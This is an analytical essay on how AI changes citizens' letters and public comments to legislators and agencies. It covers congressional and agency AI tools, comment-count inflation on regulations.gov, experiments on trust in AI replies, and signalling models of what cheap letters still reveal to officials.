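If AI makes it easier to write to government, the number of filings should grow. Chen (2026), in the trade news article *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, reports that complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that takes complaints about banks and lenders, had grown fivefold by September 2026. Chen cites the researcher Chris Schmitz's finding that ordinary people using AI, rather than fraud, caused the rise.

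Chen gives neither the starting year nor the number of complaints, so it's impossible to tell how fast they grew or whether the growth began before chatbots became common. For AI alone to explain a fivefold rise, four in every five complaints would have to be ones that nobody would have filed without it. An earlier estimate, that language models had helped write about 18 percent of the text in financial complaints by late 2024, doesn't rule this out, since it is two years old. It also measures the share of text written with AI, which rises even when people who would have complained anyway use a chatbot for the wording. Companies that file in bulk for their clients could also raise the total, with or without AI.

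Chen also cites an analysis by Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon of University College London, who found that applications to a dozen research funders had risen 57 percent since 2022. Here too, some of the growth may have other causes, such as tighter university budgets. Comments on federal rules were growing quickly well before ChatGPT, so a rising total there is also weak evidence of AI use. Better evidence would come from tracking both the number of filings and the AI share of their text over several years, and comparing subjects where people use chatbots a lot with subjects where they don't.

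### Half a million comments that nobody wrote

Until September 2026, anyone could inflate a comment total on regulations.gov by overstating how many people an attached file represented, without using AI or forging names. The docket on federal grant rules shows 496,606 comments received and 164,654 posted.

Marcum and Haddad, who exposed the flaw, later looked for other cases. They took a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed since January 2025 and compared the number of comments received with the number posted. Most matched closely. One exception was an airworthiness directive, a technical maintenance order, for a single model of Airbus Canada aircraft. Such orders usually draw a handful of comments, but this one showed 656,575 received and four posted. A Copyright Office rule about paying royalties online showed 91,510 received and none posted.

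Marcum and Haddad can't prove that anyone inflated these two counts, though they can't think of another explanation. A large gap between comments received and comments posted is not always suspicious, since the EPA often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. Its rule on which waters federal law protects could therefore show 121,798 comments received and only 2,095 posted after the flaw was fixed.

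A week after removing the question from the form, the General Services Administration relabelled the count to show that it includes unpublished comments. It has not corrected the old totals. The land management docket that Marcum and Haddad used for their test still shows more than a million comments received and 4,477 posted, so a reader who doesn't know about the test could think the proposal was one of the most contested in years.

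## How do offices and agencies use AI to read and answer?

Officials who receive letters and comments have been adopting AI too. AI-mediated communication is researchers' term for messages between people that a model writes, edits, sorts, summarises or answers. A model can take over five jobs for these officials. The table illustrates each job with the nurse's letter about rural clinics and lists documented users from 2025 and 2026.

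| Job | What happens to the nurse's letter | Documented users |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | The model labels it "rural health, opposed" | Congressional offices, two federal agencies |
| Grouping near-duplicates | The model files it with letters that use almost the same words | Brazil's Senate |
| Summarising | The model condenses it and 300 others into a paragraph | Brazilian legislators |
| Drafting a reply | The model writes an answer for an aide to check | Congressional staff, a South Dakota state senator |
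| Replying unread | The model sends an answer and nobody in the office reads either message | None with a parliament's approval |

A bad label is harder to catch than a bad draft, because an aide who reads the draft can fix it, while offices label letters so that nobody has to read them again. Errors also build up when an office does several of these jobs in a row.

### Chatbots in congressional offices

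Many congressional staff were using chatbots before Congress had chosen any for them. Scans of House network traffic in 2023 suggested that up to a quarter of House staff regularly used generative AI (Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation, *Unleashing Efficiency*). The House adopted an AI policy in September 2024 (The Spokesman-Review, *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*). A year later it began offering staff Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot they can connect to their email and files (Axios, *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House*, 2025).

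By December 2025, 150 members' offices had Copilot licences, according to the hearing record in the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026). Every office could sign up from January. The House bought 6,000 licences, and staff were using about half of them by August, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). House staff may also use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

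The Senate approved Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in March 2026. 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot* reproduces the Senate memo, which lists drafting, editing and summarising among the permitted uses of Copilot. McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices still had no access to more advanced AI tools in September.

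House guidance lets staff ask a chatbot to draft a reply but forbids them to enter constituents' information. This protects the nurse's privacy, but it makes a good reply harder to draft. An aide can easily delete her name, but the closed clinic and the seventy-mile drive might identify her almost as well, and a good reply would mention them. A cautious aide will therefore ask for a general letter on rural health, which is roughly what the office would have sent before.

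Copilot also refuses requests to criticise a party or politician, so an aide whose boss blames the other party for the clinic cuts would have to write that criticism themselves.

Many staff don't know the rules. Most of those who spoke to the Post said so, and nobody the newspaper asked could name a staffer either chamber had formally disciplined for breaking them. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) reported that staff in every training session she had given on Capitol Hill were unsure what they were allowed to do. The House's Copilot training, which Microsoft delivers, began only in February 2026.

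Offices differ widely in what they allow. One former senior Republican aide described his office's use of chatbots as a "free-for-all". Senator Elissa Slotkin's office bans staff from using AI to produce final products such as speeches, and makes unannounced checks. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time stamp, into the summary of a defence amendment. People noticed because amendments are public, but probably only the constituent would see the same mistake in a letter.

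It is harder for offices to use AI for sorting mail than for drafting, because the mail and the chatbots are usually in different systems. Ken Ward, who leads the House's digital services team, told the House hearing that contracts keep each member's constituent data in one of a few proprietary systems that other companies' software cannot access. The Post lists sorting constituent mail among current uses of AI but gives no figure for how many offices do it.

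Ward wants to build each member a store of constituent data that the member could open to approved software. At a House event in September 2025, more than 20 presenters pitched tools for Congress, including some that identify constituents' sentiment and sort their messages. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Hackathon Report 2024* (2025) had already proposed AI translation of constituents' mail and automatic routing of casework.

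Ward suggested that an invitation to cosponsor a bill could arrive with data on which of the member's constituents support and oppose it. Few offices have included that split in their mail reports, so this would greatly improve what members see. Wrong labels would also do more harm, because the member would see the figures while deciding whether to sign.

State legislators often have less help and fewer rules. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, where legislators have no full-time staff, told the Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including constituent email.

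### What drafting help does to a reply

Supporters of these tools argue that staff already can't read and answer everything properly. Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, told the hearing that Congress receives more than 81 million calls a year. Spread evenly, that would be about 2,900 a week for each member, not counting email. In written testimony, Noveck (2025) said that funding for the legislative branch had grown only 8 percent in a decade, and that more than a quarter of it goes to the Capitol Police and building renovation. For most constituents, a model's draft would replace a stock letter rather than a personal reply.

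In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) tested drafting help in an experiment that simulated this work. They hired 120 Americans who listed politics as a hobby and asked each to answer three letters as if they worked for a legislator. They took the letters, which averaged 97 words, from Resistbot and avoided openly polarising topics.

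The participants worked in Dispatch, a program the researchers built for the study. Forty of them wrote without help. Another 40 could ask GPT-3 for single sentences and choose from five suggestions each time. The remaining 40 could request a whole draft and then edit it. The researchers later asked 1,000 other people whether the replies were "helpful and reasonable", on a five-point scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

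| Help | Minutes for three replies | Words per reply | Share of text from GPT-3 | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 | 115.8 | 0% | 0.57 |
| Sentence suggestions | 15.8 | 90.5 | 51% | 0.60 |
| Whole drafts | 8.5 | 88.0 | 76% | 0.69 |

Whole drafts cut the time to reply almost in half. Sentence suggestions saved almost no time, probably because choosing among them took up the time saved. Whole drafts raised helpfulness by 0.12, or about half a step on the five-point scale. People with whole drafts changed nothing in 31 of their 120 replies, and they discarded the draft and wrote their own in only two.

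The raters gave GPT-3's unedited drafts a score of 0.62, about the same as replies that people wrote without help. They gave 0.24 to generic replies that legislators had sent in an earlier study. By this measure, most of the improvement would come from replacing the generic reply, and human editing would add a little more.

Real mail would be a harder test, because the study's suggestions took into account the legislator's party but not any particular legislator's record. One participant complained that most of the sentence suggestions began with "I agree!" People presumably like replies that agree with them, but a representative who supports the clinic cuts can't agree with the nurse. An office therefore has to give the model its member's positions. One Democratic aide told the Post that his office was exploring how to do this using the member's past statements. Noveck described a test chatbot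 that her students and the POPVOX Foundation had loaded with a member's position statements and draft bills.

Even at the faster speed of the participants given whole drafts, answering 1,000 emails would take about 47 hours, more than one person's working week. A House office can easily get that many messages in a week, so one that wanted to answer everyone individually would be tempted to skip checking the drafts. The newsletter Keeping Pace explains that AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks on their own, can already manage an inbox and send responses. It reported in spring 2026 that no parliament, including the House and Senate, had formally approved agents for internal use.

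### Do constituents trust AI replies?

Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch, who both worked on the Dispatch study, also tested how AI replies affect trust. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023) describes their two experiments. In the first, each participant saw four replies to a constituent's query. A person wrote one with AI support, a model wrote another under close human oversight, and a model wrote a third alone. The fourth was either an ordinary human reply or generic boilerplate. Participants rated whether "the legislator can be trusted". The researchers told only some of them which replies AI had helped to write.

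The boilerplate did badly, and the AI replies earned more trust, especially when a human was involved. In the second experiment, Kreps and Jakesch compared relevant AI replies with irrelevant ones, because models at the time were more prone to error.

The GovLab's conclusion that generative AI increases constituents' trust is too broad, because boilerplate is easy to improve on, and Kreps and Jakesch warn against overstating their results. The Dispatch raters saw the same mix of replies and rated those the model wrote alone about the same as those a person wrote.

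Telling people about the AI can reduce the benefit. Half the Dispatch raters saw AI replies labeled as partly generated by an AI tool. Edited drafts scored 0.65 with the label, compared with 0.69 without it, and unedited GPT-3 replies scored 0.56, compared with 0.62. The paper describes both drops as uncertain (p = 0.08 and 0.07), but the test statistic it reports for the unedited replies, 2.67, implies a p-value of about 0.008. One of those two numbers must be a mistake, and the effect may be clearer than the paper suggests. Even with the label, unedited AI replies scored more than twice as high as the legislators' generic ones.

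Later research on other kinds of writing found similar effects. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews several studies, including 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, who found that people consistently trusted individuals and organisations less after learning that they had used AI. The drop was smaller among people who already viewed AI favourably. In another study, readers trusted the text as much as before but thought its author less qualified and less hard-working. That would be a particular problem for representatives, because constituents want a reply partly as a sign that somebody made an effort.

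Constituents are even more wary of talking to a machine directly. *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Neblo, 2025) reports a 2025 survey of 1,001 American adults in which only 21 percent thought a chatbot on a member's website would be an effective way to engage. Neblo told the hearing that 80 percent had rejected chatbots for matters of substance. That claim is stronger than the published figures, because the survey question was about effectiveness and the remaining 79 percent include people who were neutral or had no opinion.

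None of these experiments measured what the office learned from the letters. A person who accepted a draft unchanged might have read the letter carefully or barely looked at it. A better reply can also mislead the constituent. If the representative's reply to the nurse mentions her seventy-mile drive, the nurse will reasonably assume that someone in the office knows about it, but a model could have taken the detail from her letter without anyone reading it.

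### Brazil, New Jersey and Boston

Brazil's Senate began asking the public for questions to put to witnesses at committee hearings well before generative AI. According to Noveck's testimony, it received 46,000 questions for 546 hearings in 2023 and 69,000 for 440 hearings in 2024, an increase from about 84 per hearing to about 157. Staff now use AI tools to remove duplicates, group similar questions and highlight the ones most relevant to the committee. Noveck said senators call to ask for the list when it's late.

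Grouping suits this job because a senator can ask only a few questions, and one well-phrased question can replace 50 similar ones with little loss. The number of people behind each question matters less than in a mail report on a bill. Brazil also has a system called Ulysses, which invites comments on legislation through online polls, groups and analyses them, and presents the results to legislators. The IPU, the international organisation of parliaments, lists the analysis of large volumes of public submissions as a separate category in its collection of parliamentary uses of AI.

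In New Jersey, people who call the state still reach a human, who uses an AI tool to search the state's information. Noveck, the official in charge of the state's AI strategy, says that such tools and other changes to the call centres have cut the time to answer a call from 40 minutes to three. The calls are presumably mostly requests for help, which are easier to answer well than opinions.

Boston is deploying Open Feedback, a tool that Noveck's students built to ask residents clarifying questions before they submit a comment. Even if the nurse had started with a single line, such a tool might have drawn out the most useful fact in her letter by asking how the clinic cuts had affected her patients.

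### Labels for public comments

Federal agencies already use AI to analyse the comments they receive. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has a generative AI tool that classifies each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral on a proposed rule. The Transportation Department uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

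*Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo by Skerry for the advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that the White House budget office has looked at using AI to sort comments into topics. The memo also describes an effort by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, to automate large parts of the regulatory process, including the analysis of up to hundreds of thousands of comments, with limited feedback from staff. A bill in Congress, H.R. 67, would add AI to the tools agencies can use to assess mass comments.

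Labelling comments as support or opposition doesn't serve agencies well, because comments aren't votes. Sentiment labels are even less useful, because they measure tone. Someone who writes "It is a disgrace that this rule took ten years" is angry but supports the rule. Sorting by topic is more helpful, since it lets a brake engineer read all the comments about brakes.

### How accurate does sorting need to be?

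For a tally of opinion, a model can make quite a few mistakes if staff know how often it makes them. Suppose a share *p* of the comments support a rule, and the model puts a fraction *e* of each side's comments on the wrong side. The share it labels as supportive will be

*q* = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 comments support a rule, the rest oppose it, and the model mislabels 5 percent of each group. It will correctly label 950 supporters but also count 450 opponents as supporters, so it will report 14 percent support when the real figure is 10 percent. If staff label a random sample by hand and find the 5 percent error rate, they can use it to calculate the real figure from the reported one.

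The correction fixes only the total. About a third of the comments in the "support" pile would still come from opponents, so anyone who read that pile, or a model's summary of it, to learn why people supported the rule would get a confused picture. The "oppose" pile would hold 8,550 comments from opponents and only 50 from supporters. The same error rate therefore distorts the record of a minority's views much more than the majority's.

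Neither agency appears to have published an error rate for its tool. A fair test would compare the tool with people doing the same work. Two staff members labelling the same comments will disagree on some of them, and a model can hardly be expected to agree with either more often than they agree with each other. The old standard in congressional offices was low, and some never recorded constituents' positions at all. Even a model that got one letter in ten wrong would give those offices information they had been throwing away.

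Summaries are harder to judge, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out something important, most likely a point that few people raised. A summary of the ten most common themes in the 2017 net neutrality docket would have covered internet freedom and government overreach, but probably not utility poles or the other gaps that the appeals court later found in the FCC's reasoning. Instructing the model to list unusual points as well as common ones would help, though someone would then have to read a long list.

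Skerry's memo quotes a further objection, that models can take in only a limited amount of text at once and may struggle with the long records that agencies compile. This limit matters less for sorting comments, which software can feed to a model one at a time, than for summarizing a whole docket. The software may have to build that summary in stages from summaries of smaller batches, and a point that one person raised could be lost at any stage.

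Grouping near-duplicates can lose information in a similar way. Suppose the nurse signs a form letter but adds a paragraph about the clinic. Software that measures how much text two letters share could group hers with 5,000 copies of the form letter, and an aide who reads one letter from the group will almost certainly miss her paragraph. Staff can avoid this if the software shows them the text that differs within each group.

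### When a model misses a significant comment

An agency that fails to answer a significant comment risks losing its rule in court. Suppose a model screens a docket and passes to staff only the comments it classifies as significant. If the docket has 100 significant comments and the model has an independent 99 percent chance of catching each one, the chance that it catches all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. The agency would overlook at least one nearly two times in three. If the chance for each comment were 99.9 percent, the agency would still overlook at least one about one time in ten.

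The actual danger may be smaller, since several commenters often raise the same point and staff need to find only one of them. Human readers also miss things, especially late in a docket of 50,000 comments. But a model may miss comments systematically. For example, if it tends to treat badly written comments as unimportant, it could pass over every comment that raises a particular problem, because the people who have that problem write similarly.

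The Administrative Procedure Act also requires an agency to reason its way to a decision and explain it. Skerry argues that an agency may have to tell a court how it prompted the model and how staff checked the results, much as agencies already have to explain the mathematical models behind their standards. According to SEJ's summary, former federal officials warned that courts could overturn rules that agencies made with AI. Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, said people generally can't understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions.

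The objection that nobody can fully explain a model's choices applies more strongly to some uses than to others. Nobody can fully explain how a tired aide decides which comments to pass on, either, and a court looks at the reasons the agency gives. If staff read the comments on each topic and write the answers themselves, the agency has reasons it can defend. If it simply accepts a model's judgment that the rest of the docket contains nothing important, it has no reasons to give for ignoring those comments.

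The Transportation Department plans to use Google's Gemini to write rules as well as sort comments, which has made critics more suspicious. Skerry quotes its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, as saying of a hypothetical rule, "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ." In *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (July 2026), Newhouse reported mounting concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. Public Citizen opposes any use of AI by agencies in rulemaking, while the administration wants the whole government to adopt AI faster and says this would serve the public more efficiently.

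A 2022 law requires agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI. An inventory can show that an agency sorts comments with software, but not what the software did with a particular comment. People who comment on a rule can still check the result. A scientist who files a toxicity study and finds no answer to it in the final rule can show a court both documents. The nurse can't check her representative's office this way, because its database is private and she would probably get the same letter even if the software had recorded her as a supporter of the cuts.

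## What can an official infer once letters cost almost nothing?

Even if software labelled every letter correctly, an official would still have to decide what the letters mean, which depends partly on how hard they were to write. The nurse spent an evening on her letter, which made it a costly signal, meaning a message that is informative because only people who care enough will make the effort to send it.

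### What a costly letter reveals

Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993) analyzes what a political leader can learn from the number of people who protest, write or take some other action at a cost to themselves. The model assumes that citizens are rational and self-interested, and that useful information is scattered among them, an idea she develops in *Information Aggregation Through Costly Political Action*. For example, one person might know that a clinic has closed, and another that a new road has cut journey times.

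Everyone is tempted to leave the writing to others, since a better policy benefits people who stayed silent as much as those who wrote. Lohmann shows that some people will write anyway, but only some of their letters are informative. People with extreme views may write regardless of what they know, hoping to push the leader their way. Others with extreme views keep quiet because they would gain if the leader decided in ignorance. Moderates who care little which policy wins don't write. The informative letters come from people Lohmann calls activist moderates, who care enough to write and whose decision to write depends on what they know.

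Suppose a party activist and the nurse both write against the bill that would cut money for rural clinics. The activist would have opposed it even if every clinic were thriving. The nurse wrote because the clinic in her town shut for a month, and she would not have written if it had stayed open. Her letter, unlike the activist's, is therefore evidence about how the clinics are doing.

A sensible leader in this model subtracts the letters that would have come anyway and changes policy if the remainder passes a threshold. In an invented example, the leader expects 1,500 people to write against any bill of this sort and will reconsider if more than 400 others join them. If 2,000 letters arrive, the remainder is 500, so the leader reconsiders. But the calculation needs a good estimate of how many letters would have come anyway. If writing tools make letters so easy to produce that the same people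 might send anywhere from 1,500 to 20,000, a pile of 10,000 could contain thousands of informative letters or none.

In Lohmann's model, citizens know different facts about a question that has the same answer for everyone, such as whether a policy works. *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* (Hill, 2022) applies similar reasoning to people who want different things. Its model has two candidates and three voters. Two of the voters prefer one policy and the third prefers the other. The candidates know which policy each voter prefers, but not how much each one cares. A lukewarm voter gains 1 from getting the preferred policy and an intense voter gains more than 2, so one intense voter can have more at stake than the other two combined.

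In Hill's model, voters who feel strongly show it by making an effort, such as volunteering or writing letters. Candidates sometimes respond by proposing the policy the majority opposes. Hill finds that the electorate as a whole can be better off than if nobody could make such an effort, because the minority sometimes gains more than the majority loses.

In both models, an action is credible because it is costly. A letter that took an evening to write shows that the subject was worth at least an evening to the writer, but one that took a minute shows little more than that the writer has an opinion.

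### One district, three piles of mail

In a hypothetical district of 100,000 adults, 60,000 support a bill and 40,000 oppose it, and the opponents feel more strongly on average. When writing takes real effort, only people who care a lot write, and the representative receives 2,000 letters against the bill and 600 in favour. When writing takes almost no effort, 10 percent of each side write. In a third case, someone also sends 20,000 forged letters against the bill.

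| | Letters against | Letters in favour | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing takes effort | 2,000 | 600 | 77% |
| Writing is nearly free | 4,000 | 6,000 | 40% |
| Nearly free, plus forgeries | 24,000 | 6,000 | 80% |

A representative who took the first pile as a guide to public opinion would be badly wrong, since most of the district supports the bill. With a good survey as well, the representative would know that 60 percent are in favour and could work out that 5 percent of opponents wrote but only 1 percent of supporters. Because writing took effort, this difference suggests that more of the opponents feel strongly.

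The second pile matches the true division of opinion exactly, but a representative with a survey already knows that division. The letters also add nothing about intensity, because the two sides wrote at the same rate. The 2,000 determined opponents are presumably still among the 4,000, but nothing distinguishes them from the rest.

The share of letters against the bill also stops matching the share of constituents against it when the two sides write at different rates. If a group supporting the bill offers its members a one-click letter tool and the opponents have none, 15 percent of supporters might write but only 5 percent of opponents. Opponents would then send 18 percent of the letters, less than half their true share of constituents. Making letters easier to write changes who writes them, and that may depend more on who has a convenient tool than on who cares about the bill.

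With the forgeries, the share against is back near where it started, although most of the letters are now forged. If the forger sent 16,000 letters instead of 20,000, the pile would contain 20,000 letters against and 6,000 in favour, exactly ten times the original numbers on each side. From the tally alone, the district would seem to have the same split of opinion as before and ten times the interest. The large total might make staff suspicious, but genuine mail has also grown almost fourfold in this example, from 2,600 letters to 10,000, so a bigger pile doesn't prove forgery.

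Losing the old signal matters less if officials should have ignored it. Hill's argument supports siding with an intense minority only when its members care a great deal more than the majority. Suppose each person who wrote when it took effort cares *k* times as much as each person who didn't. If each non-writer's stake counts as 1, the opponents' total is 38,000 + 2,000*k* and the supporters' is 59,400 + 600*k*. The opponents' total is larger only if *k* is more than about 15. A representative could reasonably doubt that *k* is that high and vote for the bill, but might still look for an amendment that met the opponents' main complaint.

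### How much a flood should change an official's mind

Bayes' rule is the standard method for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose a representative has no survey and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that most of the district opposes a bill. Then a flood of opposing letters arrives. How far the estimate should rise depends on two other probabilities: the chance *a* of such a flood if most people oppose the bill, and the chance *b* of one if most people don't. The new estimate is

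0.4*a* / (0.4*a* + 0.6*b*)

Suppose that floods are hard to produce, so that one arrives half the time when most people are opposed (*a* = 0.5) and 5 percent of the time otherwise (*b* = 0.05). A flood then raises the representative's estimate that most people are opposed from 40 percent to 87 percent. Now suppose that any group with a modest budget can produce a flood, so that one arrives 90 percent of the time when most people are opposed and 80 percent of the time otherwise. The estimate rises from 40 percent to 43 percent, so the representative has learned almost nothing from thousands of letters.

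The number of letters affects the answer only through the ratio of *a* to *b*, which falls from 10 to about 1.1. Even a flood of entirely genuine letters can be poor evidence if a small part of the district would have sent just as many genuine letters anyway.

These probabilities are invented, and a real official would not know them. An official who thought the two situations equally likely should average their probabilities, which gives *a* = 0.7, *b* = 0.425 and an estimate of 52 percent. That estimate is sensible, but far below 87 percent. The official would do better to find out who organised the letters than to count them again, since a commissioned campaign like the one that reached the Southern California air board could have produced a flood of letters under either state of opinion.

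The ratio of 10 probably overstated how much the old mail revealed about majority opinion. In the district example, opposing letters outnumbered supporting ones by more than three to one, although most people supported the bill. Mail that took effort was better evidence that many people felt strongly than that most people were on one side. But by the same arithmetic, letters that take little effort also weaken the inference that many people feel strongly.

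An official can also learn from silence. In *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (Lohmann 1995), citizens can act for the status quo, act against it or abstain, and the policymaker learns from the abstentions as well as the actions. With the numbers above, a representative who gets no flood should lower the estimate from 40 percent to about 26 percent when floods are hard to produce, and to 25 percent when they are easy. Silence is therefore about as informative in both cases, but it would occur 77 percent of the time in the first and only 16 percent in the second. It may also mean only that no organisation thought the bill worth a campaign.

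### What happened when job applications became cheap

Nobody appears to have measured how AI has changed what officials infer from letters, but *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured a similar change in hiring. It uses data from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. The sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

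A language model scored each proposal from 0 to 18 on how well the worker had tailored it to the job. The criteria included whether the worker had read the details of the posting and understood the task. The score weighted tailoring more heavily than general writing quality, and a worker who pasted in an old proposal lost the points for tailoring.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal tailored one standard deviation better than average improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250. Workers who spent longer on a proposal got higher tailoring scores, and hired workers with higher scores were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Workers spent only about a minute and a half on average reading the posting and writing the proposal, so the writing could be informative even when it took little time.

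In the months from late March 2024, the same improvement in the score was worth only about $15. Scores had risen, especially for proposals written with an AI tool that the website introduced in April 2023. Among workers who used the tool, those who spent longer got lower scores on average. Among hired workers, the score no longer predicted a five-star result, although time spent still did. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and they came to give less weight to everyone's writing.

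The proposals' scores varied more than before, but employers could no longer learn much from the differences. An office that receives a thousand lively, varied letters could be in the same position, because variety isn't evidence of effort if software produces it.

Applications per job also rose, from 29 to 63. Galdin and Silbert estimate from clicks and other data that employers considered about 12 applications per job before ChatGPT and 17 afterwards, which was a smaller share of those they received.

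The value of a tailored proposal began to fall soon after ChatGPT's release and fell further after the website introduced its own AI tool, which suggests that AI contributed to the fall. Other changes could explain part of it. The later applications came more often from workers who had never won a job on the site, and employers may have been posting different tasks.

To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. The total gain to workers and employers fell by only 1 percent, partly because nobody had to spend time writing. The simulated loss of the signal was complete, which is more extreme than the drop from $26 to $15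 that they observed.

Inflated numbers do more damage when a representative reads letters than when an employer reads job applications. The employer is looking for one good worker, and extra identical applications wouldn't make anyone more suitable. For the representative, the number of people who write can be informative in itself.

The employer also finds out whether the new worker can do the job, and so can learn from a bad hire. A representative almost never finds out whether a letter writer cared as much as the letter suggested, and could spend years trusting insincere letters or ignoring sincere ones. Readers don't automatically adjust for AI use. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though AI use is widespread.

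An individual constituent has less reason to exaggerate than a worker applying for a paid job, because they gain very little by seeming angrier than they are. Most people who send an AI-written letter to an official probably hold the view it expresses. The incentive to mislead lies mainly with organised campaigns, which want officials to think their supporters are more numerous or more determined than they are.

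### Who would write if writing were easy?

The argument for letters that take effort assumes that people write because they care. But the effort a letter takes also depends on the writer's free time, schooling and English. Suppose the nurse and a colleague would each give up two evenings to oppose the clinic cuts. The nurse needs one evening to write her letter, but her colleague, who grew up speaking another language, would need three. The two women care equally, but the office hears only from the nurse and mistakes the difference in their English for a difference in how they feel.

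In the job market, the effort of writing a tailored proposal was useful to employers because more able workers found it easier, and employers wanted to know about ability. Representatives aren't trying to find out who writes well, and if schooling makes letters easier to write, their mail will over-represent educated people whether or not those people feel more strongly.

In Neblo's 2025 survey, 22 percent of American adults said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. He thinks the true figure is about one in seven, because people exaggerate their civic activity. People with college degrees were more likely to say they had. Among those who hadn't, more than 47 percent found it too difficult or time-consuming, and more than 40 percent thought members didn't care about their concerns.

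A chatbot could remove much of the effort of writing to Congress, but not the distrust that discourages people from writing. The Institute for Democratic Engagement & Accountability (2025) reports that 65 percent of the public believe Congress is interested in what people have to say, so distrust is far from universal. But email and online petitions had already made contact much easier, and most people who contact Congress use them. If only one adult in seven writes despite this, effort can't be the only thing stopping the rest.

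There is some evidence that AI writing tools reach people who were late to get earlier technology. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* compared areas within each state by the share of residents with a bachelor's degree. In the third quarter of 2024, language models helped write an estimated 19.9 percent of the text of consumer complaints from the less educated areas and 17.4 percent from the more educated ones. Within highly urban areas, the gap was slightly wider, at 21.4 percent to 17.8 percent.

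Complaints from less educated areas were slightly more likely to be AI-assisted, although educated people usually adopt new technology first. But the figures compare areas, not individuals, so a graduate could have written any given AI-assisted complaint from a less educated area. They also don't show that AI led new people to complain, because the same people might have complained without it.

AI-assisted text settled at about 10.9 percent of complaints outside highly urban areas, compared with 18.2 percent within them. If letters to Congress follow the same pattern, language models would increase the mail from cities more than the mail from places like the nurse's town. A representative whose district includes both could then hear relatively less about rural clinics than before, even if rural residents cared about them just as much.

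Most political messages to chatbots ask for information rather than for letters. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to classify 4.3 million conversations between people and chatbots from three public collections. About 3.9 percent touched on politics or government. Of the users' political messages, 64.7 percent asked for information or explanation, 13 percent for help with writing and 11.8 percent for help with a document, such as a summary or translation. Mobilisation, party organising and help with public agencies or legal matters together made up about 1 percent.

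The writing category includes any political text, so letters to officials are only part of the 13 percent. The conversations also don't come from a representative sample of chatbot users, since people chose to use services that published them or to share them by link. But if these users are like others, chatbots may mainly help citizens understand a bill better before they decide whether to write about it. That would improve some letters and might persuade other people that they have no reason to complain.

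Schiff and Schiff, in *Generative AI like ChatGPT could help boost democracy*, tested more directly whether people would write more. In June 2023 they showed American adults an email to a state legislator about school funding and told only some of them that ChatGPT had written it. Half of those surveyed had never contacted their elected representatives.

Participants who learned about ChatGPT's role were more likely to support using AI to write to politicians. Schiff and Schiff expected them to be more willing to write as well, but they weren't. But the experiment only told people about the tool, and someone who wouldn't write after reading about a chatbot might do so if an app offered a finished letter and a send button. People who had already been in contact with government were less keen on AI letters, and Schiff and Schiff suggest that these people may want to protect the influence they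 have.

The case for making letters easier to write is therefore plausible but unproven. Its strongest version doesn't depend on AI bringing in many more people. If the mail in the district example came mostly from people with time and good English, then part of the 77 percent never measured intensity, and losing it matters less than it seems.

### How officials discount their mail

Email made letters cheaper long before chatbots did. Cluverius (2017), in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, argues that sending 10,000 emails cost about the same as sending 100, so legislators could no longer treat volume as a sign of value. He expected them to rely on trust instead. In his survey of state legislators, receiving more messages had no effect on their responsiveness on prominent issues and reduced it on less prominent ones.

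This finding seems to conflict with the Michigan experiment, in which a few dozen phone calls won votes on a little-noticed bill. Both results could be right, since Cluverius measured legislators' survey answers, not their votes. A legislator may also listen to 20 people who have noticed an obscure bill but become suspicious when 2,000 write about it in the same week.

Congressional offices adopted a simpler rule and gave less weight to messages with the same wording. The Congressional Management Foundation's *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress* reports that identical email campaigns are becoming less effective, and advises groups to build relationships with lawmakers instead. Its evidence includes a survey of junior staff.

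The rule worked because writing one's own letter took more effort than signing a form. A campaign can now give every supporter a different letter, so an office that keeps the old rule will mistake a one-click message for one the sender composed. If the office starts to doubt every polished letter, it will also discount people like the nurse, who did the work themselves.

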